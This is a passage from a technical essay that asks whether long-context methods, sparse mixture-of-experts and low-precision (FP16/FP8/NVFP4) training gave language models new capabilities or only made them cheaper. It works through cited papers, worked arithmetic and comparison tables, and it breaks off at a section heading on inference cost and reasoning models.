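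A smaller cache was nearly as important for serving such models at a reasonable price, but there were several ways to get one. Developers can share keys and values, compress them or store them with fewer bits. They can also limit most layers to nearby tokens, as Google does in its open model Gemma 4 31B, where many layers use only the last 1,024 tokens. Multi-query attention, which shares keys and values, was public about half a year before GPT-3. But at GPT-3's context length of 2,048 tokens, the cache of the 80-layer model takes only 5 gigabytes even without sharing, so there was little reason to give up quality for a smaller one. Only training on long texts has no obvious substitute. Ring attention and YaRN can be replaced, mostly by methods that need more training compute or hardware.

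The dates are consistent with FlashAttention having helped. Context windows hardly grew in the two years before it, then grew about 250-fold between late 2022 and early 2024. GPT-4's 32,000-token version came out before grouped-query attention, YaRN or ring attention was public, so models could probably reach that length without them, unless OpenAI had its own unpublished equivalents. Windows then grew another 30-fold within about a year. Because all three techniques appeared during that time, and companies were also buying more and faster chips, the dates don't show how much each contributed.

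Since 2024, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 have made attention faster on each new generation of chips, but the standard window has stayed at about a million tokens. Cost is one likely reason. OpenAI charges twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output when a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens. But Anthropic had dropped its surcharge for long prompts by March 2026 (Willison, 2026) and hasn't moved to a larger window since. A larger window may not be worth much to users yet, because retrieval scores still fall well before the end of many existing windows and compaction works about as well on many tasks.

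## Whether sparse mixture-of-experts adds capability or only saves compute

Most methods for long contexts save memory, but mixture-of-experts (MoE) uses extra memory to save arithmetic. It lets developers add parameters while the arithmetic per token stays about the same. Unlike FlashAttention, it also changes the function a model computes. An MoE model could therefore have abilities that dense models lack, or it could just be a way to get a similar model with less compute.

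### How a token reaches its experts

In a transformer layer, attention comes first. Then each token passes separately through a feed-forward network, which multiplies the token's list of numbers by one table of parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second table. These networks hold most of a transformer's parameters and take most of its FLOPs, as Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. An MoE layer replaces the single network with many of them, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses between them. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) divides the work into four stages:

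1. The router multiplies the token's numbers by its own small table of parameters and gets one score per expert. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the router picks the k experts with the largest weights.
2. The software groups the tokens by expert and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts.
3. Each chosen expert processes its tokens.
4. The results travel back, and the layer adds them up, each multiplied by its expert's weight.

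If pᵢ is the weight of expert i and Eᵢ(x) is its result for token x, then

output = sum of pᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the k chosen experts

Suppose a layer has four experts with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. If the first expert returns 10 and the second returns 20, the output is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 11. The layer skips the other two experts for this token, though it may use them for the next one.

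Nothing in this procedure makes the router use all the experts equally. If it sends most tokens to a few experts, the GPUs that hold them become a bottleneck while the others sit idle. Developers therefore often add a penalty for uneven load to the training error. They can also cap the number of tokens per expert and let the excess skip that expert.

Moving the tokens is expensive as well. Suppose 64 GPUs share a layer's experts, and each GPU starts with 4,096 tokens of 7,168 numbers. If each token goes to eight experts, a GPU sends about

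4,096 × 8 × 7,168 × 63/64 ≈ 231 million numbers

or 0.46 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, this takes about 9 milliseconds, and the results take as long to come back. If each expert has 44 million parameters, its share of the arithmetic takes an H100 only about 3 milliseconds at peak speed. Engineers can use faster links between nearby GPUs and overlap transfers with arithmetic, but NVIDIA reports that without such work, moving tokens can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time of Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and less than half of DeepSeek-V3's.

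The standard software also copies each token once for every expert it goes to. *Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training* (Tarafder, Kestor and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on eight H100s with eight experts per token. Memory use was around 14 gigabytes for most of the run but jumped to as much as 51 gigabytes in the MoE layers. The paper's alternative lets the GPUs pass the experts' parameters around a ring and leave the tokens where they are, much as ring attention passes keys and values. It ran single layers about twice as fast on average.

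So while FlashAttention saves more time than its FLOP count suggests, MoE tends to save less.

### DeepSeek-V3's two parameter counts

DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each MoE layer and sends each token to eight of them. NVIDIA puts its size at 685 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. Another common figure for the total is 671 billion, which gives almost the same ratio. By the rule of thumb for training compute, each token costs

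6 × 37 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs

whereas a dense model with 685 billion parameters would need

6 × 685 billion ≈ 4.1 × 10¹² FLOPs

or about 18 times as much. The ratio is below 256 / 8 = 32 because every token also uses the attention layers and other shared parts.

Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is about 58 days on 2,000 chips. At the same speed per chip, a dense model of the same total size would have taken that cluster almost three years to train on the same text, far longer than Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months for the longest sensible run. But a richer developer could have trained the dense model. It would take about 52 million GPU-hours, and Meta used 30.8 million on somewhat better chips to train the dense Llama 3.1 405B.

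Sparse mixture-of-experts models save compute but not memory, because every expert has to stay loaded in case the next token is routed to it. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 1.37 terabytes and needs at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one.

An MoE model also needs more simultaneous users than a dense model to run efficiently. By the earlier estimate, an H100 needs nearly 300 simultaneous requests to make full use of each parameter it reads from memory. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert gets on average one token in 32, so making full use of the experts' parameters takes over 9,000 requests. A large company has that many, but someone running the model at home doesn't.

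### From eight large experts to hundreds of small ones

The idea of combining specialized networks through a learned gate dates from the early 1990s. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues brought it to modern language models by putting a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer between LSTM layers, so large MoE models didn't originally depend on the transformer. GShard, a Google system from 2020, spread a transformer's experts across many chips and added a penalty for uneven loads.

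Google's Switch Transformer simplified the design by sending each token to just one expert, and reached more than a trillion parameters. It trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same FLOPs per token, according to Sanderson and colleagues. Because both models used the same compute per token, the speedup came from needing about a seventh as many training steps to reach the same quality. FlashAttention instead sped up training by making each step shorter.

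Recent open models have many more experts and use a smaller share of them. Tarafder and colleagues give these figures:

| Model | Date | Experts per layer | Used for each token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | September 2025 | 512 | 10 | 2.0% |
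| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |

Qwen model names give the total and active parameter counts. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, also from February 2026, has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token, a ratio of about 23. Developers of closed models mostly keep their designs secret, but Tarafder and colleagues describe MoE as common among frontier systems.

Smaller experts give the router more choice for the same amount of arithmetic. A layer that picks one of 64 experts has 64 options. If each expert is cut into four and the router picks four of the 256 pieces, the layer has about 175 million options. Krajewski and colleagues call the number of pieces per expert the granularity. In one of their tests, cutting each expert into eight pieces gave the best results for a given training time. With 16 pieces, the extra time spent on routing outweighed the benefit.

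### Estimates of the gain from 2 to 40

Researchers disagree widely about how much training compute MoE saves:

| Source or comparison | Gain over dense models | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2 | Assumed constant |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B against Llama 2 7B | 2.5 | – |
| Switch Transformer | 7 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | – |
| *Towards Greater Leverage* | More than 7 | 10²² FLOPs |
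| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| Krajewski and colleagues | More than 40 | Above 10²⁵ FLOPs |

The lowest figure, 2, and one of the highest, 11, are easy to discount. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test MoE, because routing and load balancing make it hard to study in small models. They took the twofold gain from earlier papers as a cautious estimate, and they acknowledge that the gains from newer ways of adding experts might grow with scale. Their study also stops in 2023, before designs with hundreds of small experts became common. The 11-fold figure is just the ratio of GPU-hours for two models that also differ in their training data, attention design and number format. Sanderson and colleagues, who calculated it, consider the Switch Transformer's sevenfold figure more reliable.

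The remaining two studies fitted scaling laws to MoE models. *Towards Greater Leverage*, by the Ling team at China's Ant Group, trained more than 300 models and measured how the gain depends on the share of active experts, expert granularity and training compute. The paper doesn't state the bases of the logarithms in its formula. With bases that reproduce its predicted sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOPs, the formula gives about a 4.5-fold gain at 10²⁰, less than a quarter of what Krajewski and colleagues found there.

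The Ling team suggests several reasons for the gap:

- Krajewski and colleagues built models that store 64 times as many expert parameters as they use for a token, while the Ling team's basic design uses 1 in 32 of the selectable experts. Sparser models have a larger gain.
- Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings throughout. The Ling team tuned the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, and found that MoE models need larger batches than dense ones.
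- The two studies define granularity differently, so experts with the same nominal granularity are half as large in the Ling team's models.

The formulas also have different inputs. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared five earlier scaling laws and found that none included all four of total parameters, active parameters, amount of training text and granularity. Two formulas can each fit their own experiments and still give different predictions for a model that neither team trained.

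Both predictions also extrapolate, but by very different amounts. The models in the study by Krajewski and colleagues had at most 3.7 billion parameters, of which about 58 million were active, and trained on at most 130 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, each training run used at most 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the prediction for 10²⁵ FLOPs concerns runs more than 200,000 times as large.

The Ling team fitted its formula to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, then tested it at a larger scale. The team trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The MoE run took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a seventh as much as the dense run. Their final training errors differed by less than 0.01, and the MoE model scored slightly higher on benchmarks, averaging 45.5 against 44.0. The best-supported estimate at this scale is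 therefore a gain in compute efficiency of about seven times, though the test compared only one pair of models.

Older results that made MoE look worse may come from training every model on the same amount of text. A 2022 study trained all its models on 130 billion tokens and found that the advantage of MoE disappeared for large enough models. But MoE models learn slowly at first and benefit more from extra text. For a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the Ling team's formulas give an optimal training set of about 180 billion tokens for a dense model and about 320 billion for an MoE model, which would use less compute per token.

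Forethought cites both scaling studies as evidence that the gain grows with compute and is probably larger than 2. But it grows slowly. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 26% under the Ling team's formula and by about 15% in the predictions of Krajewski and colleagues, compared with an estimated 1.9-fold rise in the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also discusses when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents, in which case the gain wouldn't grow with compute.

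### Stored knowledge and reasoning

A lower average prediction error doesn't tell us which abilities improved. Extra experts might help a model remember facts without helping it work through a problem, since only a few experts still process each token. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested these abilities separately by training dense and MoE models on one task that needs only memory and another that needs reasoning.

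In the memory task, each model learned phone books of invented five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, with between 100,000 and 3 million entries. The measure was the largest book the model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. That size depended on the model's total parameters, regardless of how many were active. An MoE model with 42 million active parameters remembered more than a dense model with ten times as many.

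For the reasoning task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. They were trained on a million networks and tested on 1,000 new ones. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy mostly followed the number of active parameters.

Jelassi and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation. To memorize n arbitrary yes-or-no labels, a dense model needs roughly n parameters, because there are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels and each set needs its own setting of the parameters. An MoE model also needs about n parameters in total, but its router can divide the examples among K experts. If each token is a list of m numbers, the active parameters grow roughly as

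n/K + K × m

With a million labels, m = 100 and 100 experts, about 20,000 parameters are active instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The reasoning result concerns a simpler problem, whether any point in a network is directly connected to both a given start and a given end. In a one-layer model, attention has to compress the relevant connections into a short list of numbers before the experts process them. If the list is too short, it loses information that no number of experts can recover. A dense model with a longer list can solve the problem. For the same total number of parameters, a model with 64 experts has lists about an eighth as long as the dense model's. The proof doesn't cover models with many layers or models that write out intermediate steps.

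Jelassi and colleagues also found this pattern in models they trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. The MoE models matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on factual questions, but did worse on common sense and mathematics.

That comparison puts MoE at a disadvantage, because a dense model with the same total size uses far more compute. Among models with the same perplexity, the MoE models were better on factual questions and about equal on reasoning, and they could reach that perplexity with fewer active parameters. So MoE still saves compute on reasoning tasks, but less than you would expect from its total parameter count.

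*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) is less favourable to MoE. It varied the number of experts, the number used for each token and the width of the model, and found that models that used more experts per token reasoned better even when their pre-training error was the same. Reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 14 trillion tokens for a model with 685 billion parameters. It got worse when models had too little text for their size, while memorization kept benefiting from more parameters. Sparser models still had the advantage when text was abundant.

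The Ling team's pair of models doesn't divide so neatly between knowledge and reasoning:

| Test | Subject | Dense, 6.1 billion parameters | MoE, 0.85 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 68.6 | 75.2 |
| BBH | Difficult tasks from BIG-Bench | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH | Difficult maths | 23.7 | 29.8 |
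| HumanEval-Plus | Programming | 35.4 | 51.8 |

The MoE model lost clearly on only one of the last four tests, BBH, whereas it should have lost clearly on all four if reasoning depended only on active parameters. One possible reason is that it had 57 training tokens per stored parameter, well above the level at which a shortage of text seems to hurt reasoning. Single scores are also unreliable. The MoE model led by 16 points on HumanEval-Plus but by less than 4 on HumanEval, an earlier version of the same test.

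Extra experts clearly add stored knowledge. Their effect on reasoning is smaller and less certain, and it seems to depend on how many experts process each token and how much text the model trains on.

### What a dense model would have needed

Sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) could still be only a way to save compute if a large enough dense model could do everything the MoE model does, even though MoE isn't an exact optimization.

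Krajewski and colleagues assume that an MoE model is unlikely to beat a dense model with the same total parameter count, all of them active. If they are right, then for models trained on the same text, the gain in compute efficiency can't exceed total parameters divided by active parameters. That limit is about 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 20 for the Ling team's test model, whose measured gain was 7.

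With that limit, a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would have taken at most about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1 405B. Developers could also have built the trillion-parameter models of the early 2020s as dense models. At GPT-3's cost per parameter, training a dense model of that size on the same text would have cost roughly $26 million. In both cases, MoE let developers build a large model sooner or for less money than with a dense design.

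The argument that a large enough speedup is a new capability is stronger when the richest developers adopt MoE. Suppose a company had spent Meta's 30.8 million GPU-hours on an MoE model with 405 billion active parameters and DeepSeek-V3's ratio of total to active parameters. The model would have about 7.5 trillion parameters in total. Training a dense model of that size on the same text would take around 570 million GPU-hours, or about eight months on 100,000 GPUs. Few if any developers could have done that in 2024, though it was possible in principle and clusters have grown since.

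Such a model would most reliably gain knowledge, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the gain would be sudden. The phone-book models remembered more entries as their total size grew. A model that knows more rare facts may become able to do some practical task, such as recognizing an unusual disease, but none of these studies identified a task that only MoE models could do.

If what matters is whether the gain grows with scale, MoE falls between a constant gain and the change from LSTMs to transformers. Both scaling studies support classifying MoE as compute-dependent over the range they tested. But if the gain can't exceed the ratio of total to active parameters, it can't keep growing for a fixed design. If the Ling team's trend continued, the design of its test model would reach that limit between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOPs.

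Developers can raise the limit by adding experts, but with diminishing returns. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of experts would increase the gain at 10²² FLOPs only from about 7 to about 14, and the memory needed to store them would keep growing.

If capability means what a model can do within a fixed budget, whether sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) adds any depends on which resource is scarce. A user with one 80-gigabyte GPU can run a dense model with 37 billion parameters but not DeepSeek-V3, so the extra experts don't help that user. Memory limits don't always favour dense models, though. *Towards Greater Leverage* cites a 2025 study in which MoE models beat dense ones under the same limit on memory or total parameters. This is possible because an MoE model uses less compute per token, so it can train on more text with the same compute.

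## Whether low-precision training allowed larger models

Sparse mixture-of-experts models use extra memory to save arithmetic, while training with fewer bits per number could save both. Developers used to train neural networks mostly with 32-bit numbers but have since moved to 16, 8 and in some cases 4 bits. Budzinskiy and colleagues call such mixed-precision arithmetic "a fundamental driver of scale in modern deep learning". Halving the size of each number lets a finished model twice as large fit in the same memory, since 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each and 350 at 16. During training, however, most of the memory holds things other than the parameters, so halving the size of the parameters does not by itself make room for a model twice as large.

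### How 16-bit training works

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between an exponent, which sets the range of values it can represent, and a fraction, which sets its precision.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Approximate range of positive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 65,504 |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸ |
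| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 0.002 to 448 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 to 6 |

Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, described what became the standard recipe for FP16. The software keeps a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits. At each training step:

1. It rounds the master copy to a 16-bit working copy.
2. The forward and backward passes multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits. Long sums, such as those in softmax, also use 32 bits.
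3. The software uses the resulting gradients, which measure how the error depends on each parameter, to update the master copy in 32 bits.

Training needs the master copy because it consists of many tiny changes. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a parameter equals 1 and each step should add 0.0001, FP16 rounds the result back to 1. After 10,000 steps the parameter is still 1, when it should be 2. When Narang and colleagues updated the 16-bit parameters of a Mandarin speech model directly, the model lost 80% of its accuracy.

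Another problem is that FP16 rounds very small gradients, such as 2⁻²⁶, to zero. Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the model's error, also called the loss, by a constant before the backward pass. With a constant of 8, every gradient becomes 8 times as large, and 2⁻²⁶ becomes 2⁻²³, which FP16 can represent. The software then divides the gradients by 8 before it updates the parameters. An object-detection model that failed to train in FP16 without scaling reached 77.1% with it, compared with 76.9% in FP32. Too large a constant pushes some gradients past FP16's maximum of 65,504, so current software adjusts the constant automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a procedure in which the software skips the update and lowers the constant after an overflow, then raises it after a long stretch without one.

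Narang and colleagues matched FP32 results with low-precision training on image classification, translation and speech recognition, using the same settings. Their largest speech model had only 215 million parameters. They reported that memory use roughly halved and that many individual operations ran 2 to 6 times as fast on Nvidia's V100, but they left the speedup of whole training runs to future work.

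### From bfloat16 to 4-bit numbers

BF16 has the same exponent range as FP32, so it doesn't need loss scaling, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. But it is less precise, with neighbouring values about 0.8% apart, so it needs a master copy even more than FP16 does. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in BF16, and most later studies use the format as their baseline.

DeepSeek-V3 was the best-known early example of 8-bit training at large scale. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. In DeepSeek's tests on smaller models, 8-bit training gave a loss within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training.

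A 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Nvidia's NVFP4 format makes so few values usable by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. Suppose the largest number in a block is 12, so the scale is 2. The format then stores 3.4 as 1.5 × 2 = 3, and 0.4 becomes zero. If small gradients always became zero, training would be biased, so the software rounds gradients randomly. Dividing 0.4 by the scale gives 0.2, which the software rounds to 0.5 with 40% probability and to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.2.

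*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) tested this on a model with 12 billion parameters. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply by a table of parameters) in BF16, because training diverged when all of them used 4 bits. It also mixed the numbers in each block before some multiplications to spread out unusually large values. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) adapted the recipe to mixture-of-experts models, and the company then used it to train the two larger models in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined techniques from several groups into an improved version of the recipe.

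| Model | Format | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss compared with more bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | Within 0.25% of BF16, in smaller models |
| NVIDIA's test model | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% above FP8 for most of training, slightly over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVFP4 | 120 billion, 12 billion active | 25 trillion | Under 0.6% above BF16, in a smaller model |
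| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVFP4 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% above BF16 on average, in short comparison runs |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% above BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, MoE | NVFP4 | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% above BF16 |

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is less direct than the others. NVIDIA switched the partly trained model to BF16 at three points, for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses, rather than training a second copy in BF16. The gap fell to 0.03% after the switch at 16 trillion tokens, but this isn't evidence in favor of 4-bit training, because training had started to diverge in both versions. It does suggest that the number format didn't cause the instability.

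NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra performs about as well as other leading open models, including Kimi K2.6, and says its training was the largest stable 4-bit run the company knows of. The companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish such details about training.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most language models train with an optimizer called Adam. For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient. In simplified form, with typical constants:

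m ← 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

v ← 0.95 × v + 0.05 × g²

parameter ← parameter − learning rate × m / √v

Dividing by √v gives parameters with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. Both averages have to stay in memory for the whole run. Together with the parameters and gradients, they take up this many bytes per parameter:

| Stored for each parameter | Plain 32-bit | Standard mixed precision | DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | NVFP4 |
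|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Master copy | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 13 | 16.6 |

Standard mixed precision saves 2 bytes on the working copy and 2 on the gradient, then spends all 4 on the master copy. For a model of GPT-3's size, the total is

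175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes

with either method. A GPU with 80 gigabytes can hold this state for at most 5 billion parameters, whether the arithmetic uses 16 or 32 bits.

The 8-bit and 4-bit methods hardly change the memory needed per parameter. DeepSeek saved memory by storing Adam's two averages in BF16, which it could have done without 8-bit arithmetic. The 3 bytes saved per parameter come to about 2 terabytes for the whole model, or the memory of about 25 GPUs in a cluster of about 2,000. NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe keeps the master copy, gradients and averages in 32 bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model trained with NVFP4 that also kept its working copy in BF16. It needed 18 bytes per parameter, which is more than plain 32-bit training needs.

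The memory savings that Narang and colleagues reported came mostly from activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. Their models were small and processed large batches of data, so activations took up most of the memory. Storing activations in 16 bits also saves memory in large language models. If we assume, roughly, that each of GPT-3's 96 layers saves 15 lists of 12,288 numbers per token, the activations for one text of 2,048 tokens take up 145 gigabytes in 32 bits and 72 in 16.

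But developers can also save only each layer's input and recalculate the other activations during the backward pass, much as FlashAttention recalculates attention weights. This repeats the forward pass, adding 2 FLOPs per parameter per token to the usual 6, a third more arithmetic. Stored in 32 bits, the saved inputs would take less than 10 gigabytes, far less than the full set of 16-bit activations.

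### Splitting a model across many GPUs

The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, so its training state takes 24 gigabytes and fits on one GPU. GPT-3's is more than 100 times as large. Developers have to divide a training state that large among many GPUs, which they do in three main ways, often combined.

- **ZeRO** (2020) improves on data parallelism, in which every GPU holds the whole model and processes different texts. ZeRO gives each GPU only a share of the averages, gradients and parameters, and the GPUs send each other what they need for each layer. With 1,000 GPUs, each one permanently stores 2.8 gigabytes of a 175-billion-parameter model's state instead of 2.8 terabytes.
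- **Tensor parallelism** cuts up the tables of parameters within each layer. Every GPU computes part of the layer's result, and they combine the parts. This takes fast connections, because they exchange data in every layer.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each GPU a few consecutive layers. The last GPU has to wait for the first to finish at the start of a batch, and the first waits for the last at the end. With 8 GPUs and a batch cut into 32 pieces, each GPU is idle for 7/39, or about 18%, of the time.

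All three compute the same function as a single GPU would if one large enough existed, apart from rounding differences. Barnett estimates that developing ZeRO took a negligible number of FLOPs but required hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s, roughly 600 times the speed needed for the transformer.

These three methods of splitting a model across GPUs explain the growth in trainable model size much better than 16-bit numbers do. A developer who used all three and had enough GPUs could have held GPT-3's training state in 32-bit form. 16-bit arithmetic alone would not have let a developer train the model on any GPU of the time, except by moving the state back and forth from slower memory. Lower precision did speed up training across GPUs, since 16-bit gradients and activations take half as long to send between them as 32-bit ones.

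### What the speedup was worth

Low precision could still have allowed larger models by saving time. Narang and colleagues report that recent GPUs do arithmetic 2 to 8 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32. GPT-3's two-week training run would therefore have taken at most 4 to 16 weeks in 32 bits on the same number of chips, which is slow and expensive but possible. 8-bit arithmetic is at most twice as fast as 16-bit, so DeepSeek-V3's 58-day training run would have taken at most 116 days in 16 bits.

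If developers increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla study recommends, training compute grows with the square of model size. An eightfold speedup then allows a model about 2.8 times as large to be trained in the same time, and a twofold speedup allows one about 1.4 times as large. These gains are useful but much smaller than the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

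The speedup of a whole run is also much smaller than the speedup of its multiplications. Nvidia's GB200 chip multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as BF16 numbers. In the run with 16% of the linear layers in BF16, Amdahl's law limits the speedup of those layers together to

1 / (0.16 + 0.84/4) ≈ 2.7

and attention and the optimizer gain nothing. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that NVFP4 made training about 20% faster than BF16 overall. By the same formula, that is what a fourfold speedup of only 22% of the running time would give.

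Developers have to weigh the speedup from low precision against the higher loss. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, making up a 1% gap takes 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22 times as much compute, which would cancel a 20% speedup. A 0.4% gap would take about 8% more compute. Both figures are probably too low, because more compute can't remove part of the loss, and the gap is a larger share of the part it can reduce.

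The extra loss may matter less on actual tasks. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version. It was slightly ahead in maths and about 3 points behind in coding, though NVIDIA suspects the coding result is noise. Developers can also train the last part of a run in BF16, which closes some of the gap. The Dory team did this for the last quarter of its 6 trillion tokens.

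### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to work out how many bits are best. They trained 465 small models with 3 to 16 bits per number and found that lower precision acts like a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters, trained with P bits throughout, performs like a full-precision model with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters. The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. There are three factors because the model's parameters, its activations and its attention keys and values each lose something.

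Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of training is proportional to N × P for a given amount of text. A developer who halves the number of bits can therefore double the model for the same money. With γ = 4, a round value that roughly reproduces their conclusions, this gives:

| Bits | Share of parameters that count | Model size at equal cost | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
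| 8 | 65% | 2 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 6% | 8 | 0.49 |

Low precision favours larger models, but only up to a point. Kumar and colleagues estimated that the optimal training precision is 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. They warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to reach the same loss. Byrnes's floor of 1 bit per number would therefore be well below the useful range.

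They also found an exception for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text, where the best precision rises with the amount of text. Reducing precision after training also degrades these models more. Past some point, further training in 16 bits makes the lower-precision version worse.

Their models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, which now looks like too few. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. Their own 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. This may not happen with every design, since the Dory team trained on 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers from 4-bit precision.

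*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that predictions from the formula of Kumar and colleagues deviated significantly from measured results at low precision. It also found that training a low-precision model on more than a certain amount of text makes it worse, though larger models and smaller blocks raise that limit. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) suggests why one formula may not be enough. In its simplified mathematical model of training, how fast the error falls with compute depends on where rounding happens.

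NVIDIA's results seem to contradict the idea that 4 bits is too few, but the label "4-bit" is misleading. With 16% of the linear layers in BF16 and the rest at 4.5 bits, the layers of the 12-billion-parameter model average

0.16 × 16 + 0.84 × 4.5 ≈ 6.3 bits

which isn't far from the predicted optimum. The loss gap also shrank in NVIDIA's experiments as models grew, from under 1% with 3 billion active parameters to under 0.6% with 8 billion. The formula predicts this too, because the part of the loss that depends on model size gets smaller in larger models. It treats the lost parameters as a constant share, so in its terms the gain from low precision doesn't grow with scale.

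### Formats and the chips built for them

The gain in speed depends on the chip. Nvidia's V100 was its first GPU with circuits that multiply FP16 matrices and add up the results in FP32. Narang and colleagues ran their speech experiments on older chips that could use 16-bit numbers only for storage, so those runs tested accuracy but not speed. NVFP4 speeds up arithmetic on Blackwell chips but not on the H100. Even on Blackwell, 6-bit numbers run no faster than 8-bit ones. With the same training method, 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the newer GB300.

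The chip's extra speed is useless for training until someone finds a recipe that keeps the model accurate, and the recipe saves little time without the chip. Analysts could therefore easily count this gain twice, as Byrnes warned.

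## Whether cheap inference had to come before reasoning models

Most of the speedups described so far mattered because they made training cheaper. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, also depend heavily on the price of inference. OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. The fall in token prices led to a new capability if developers could not have built such models without it; otherwise, it only helped the models spread.

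### Paying for tokens in training and in answers

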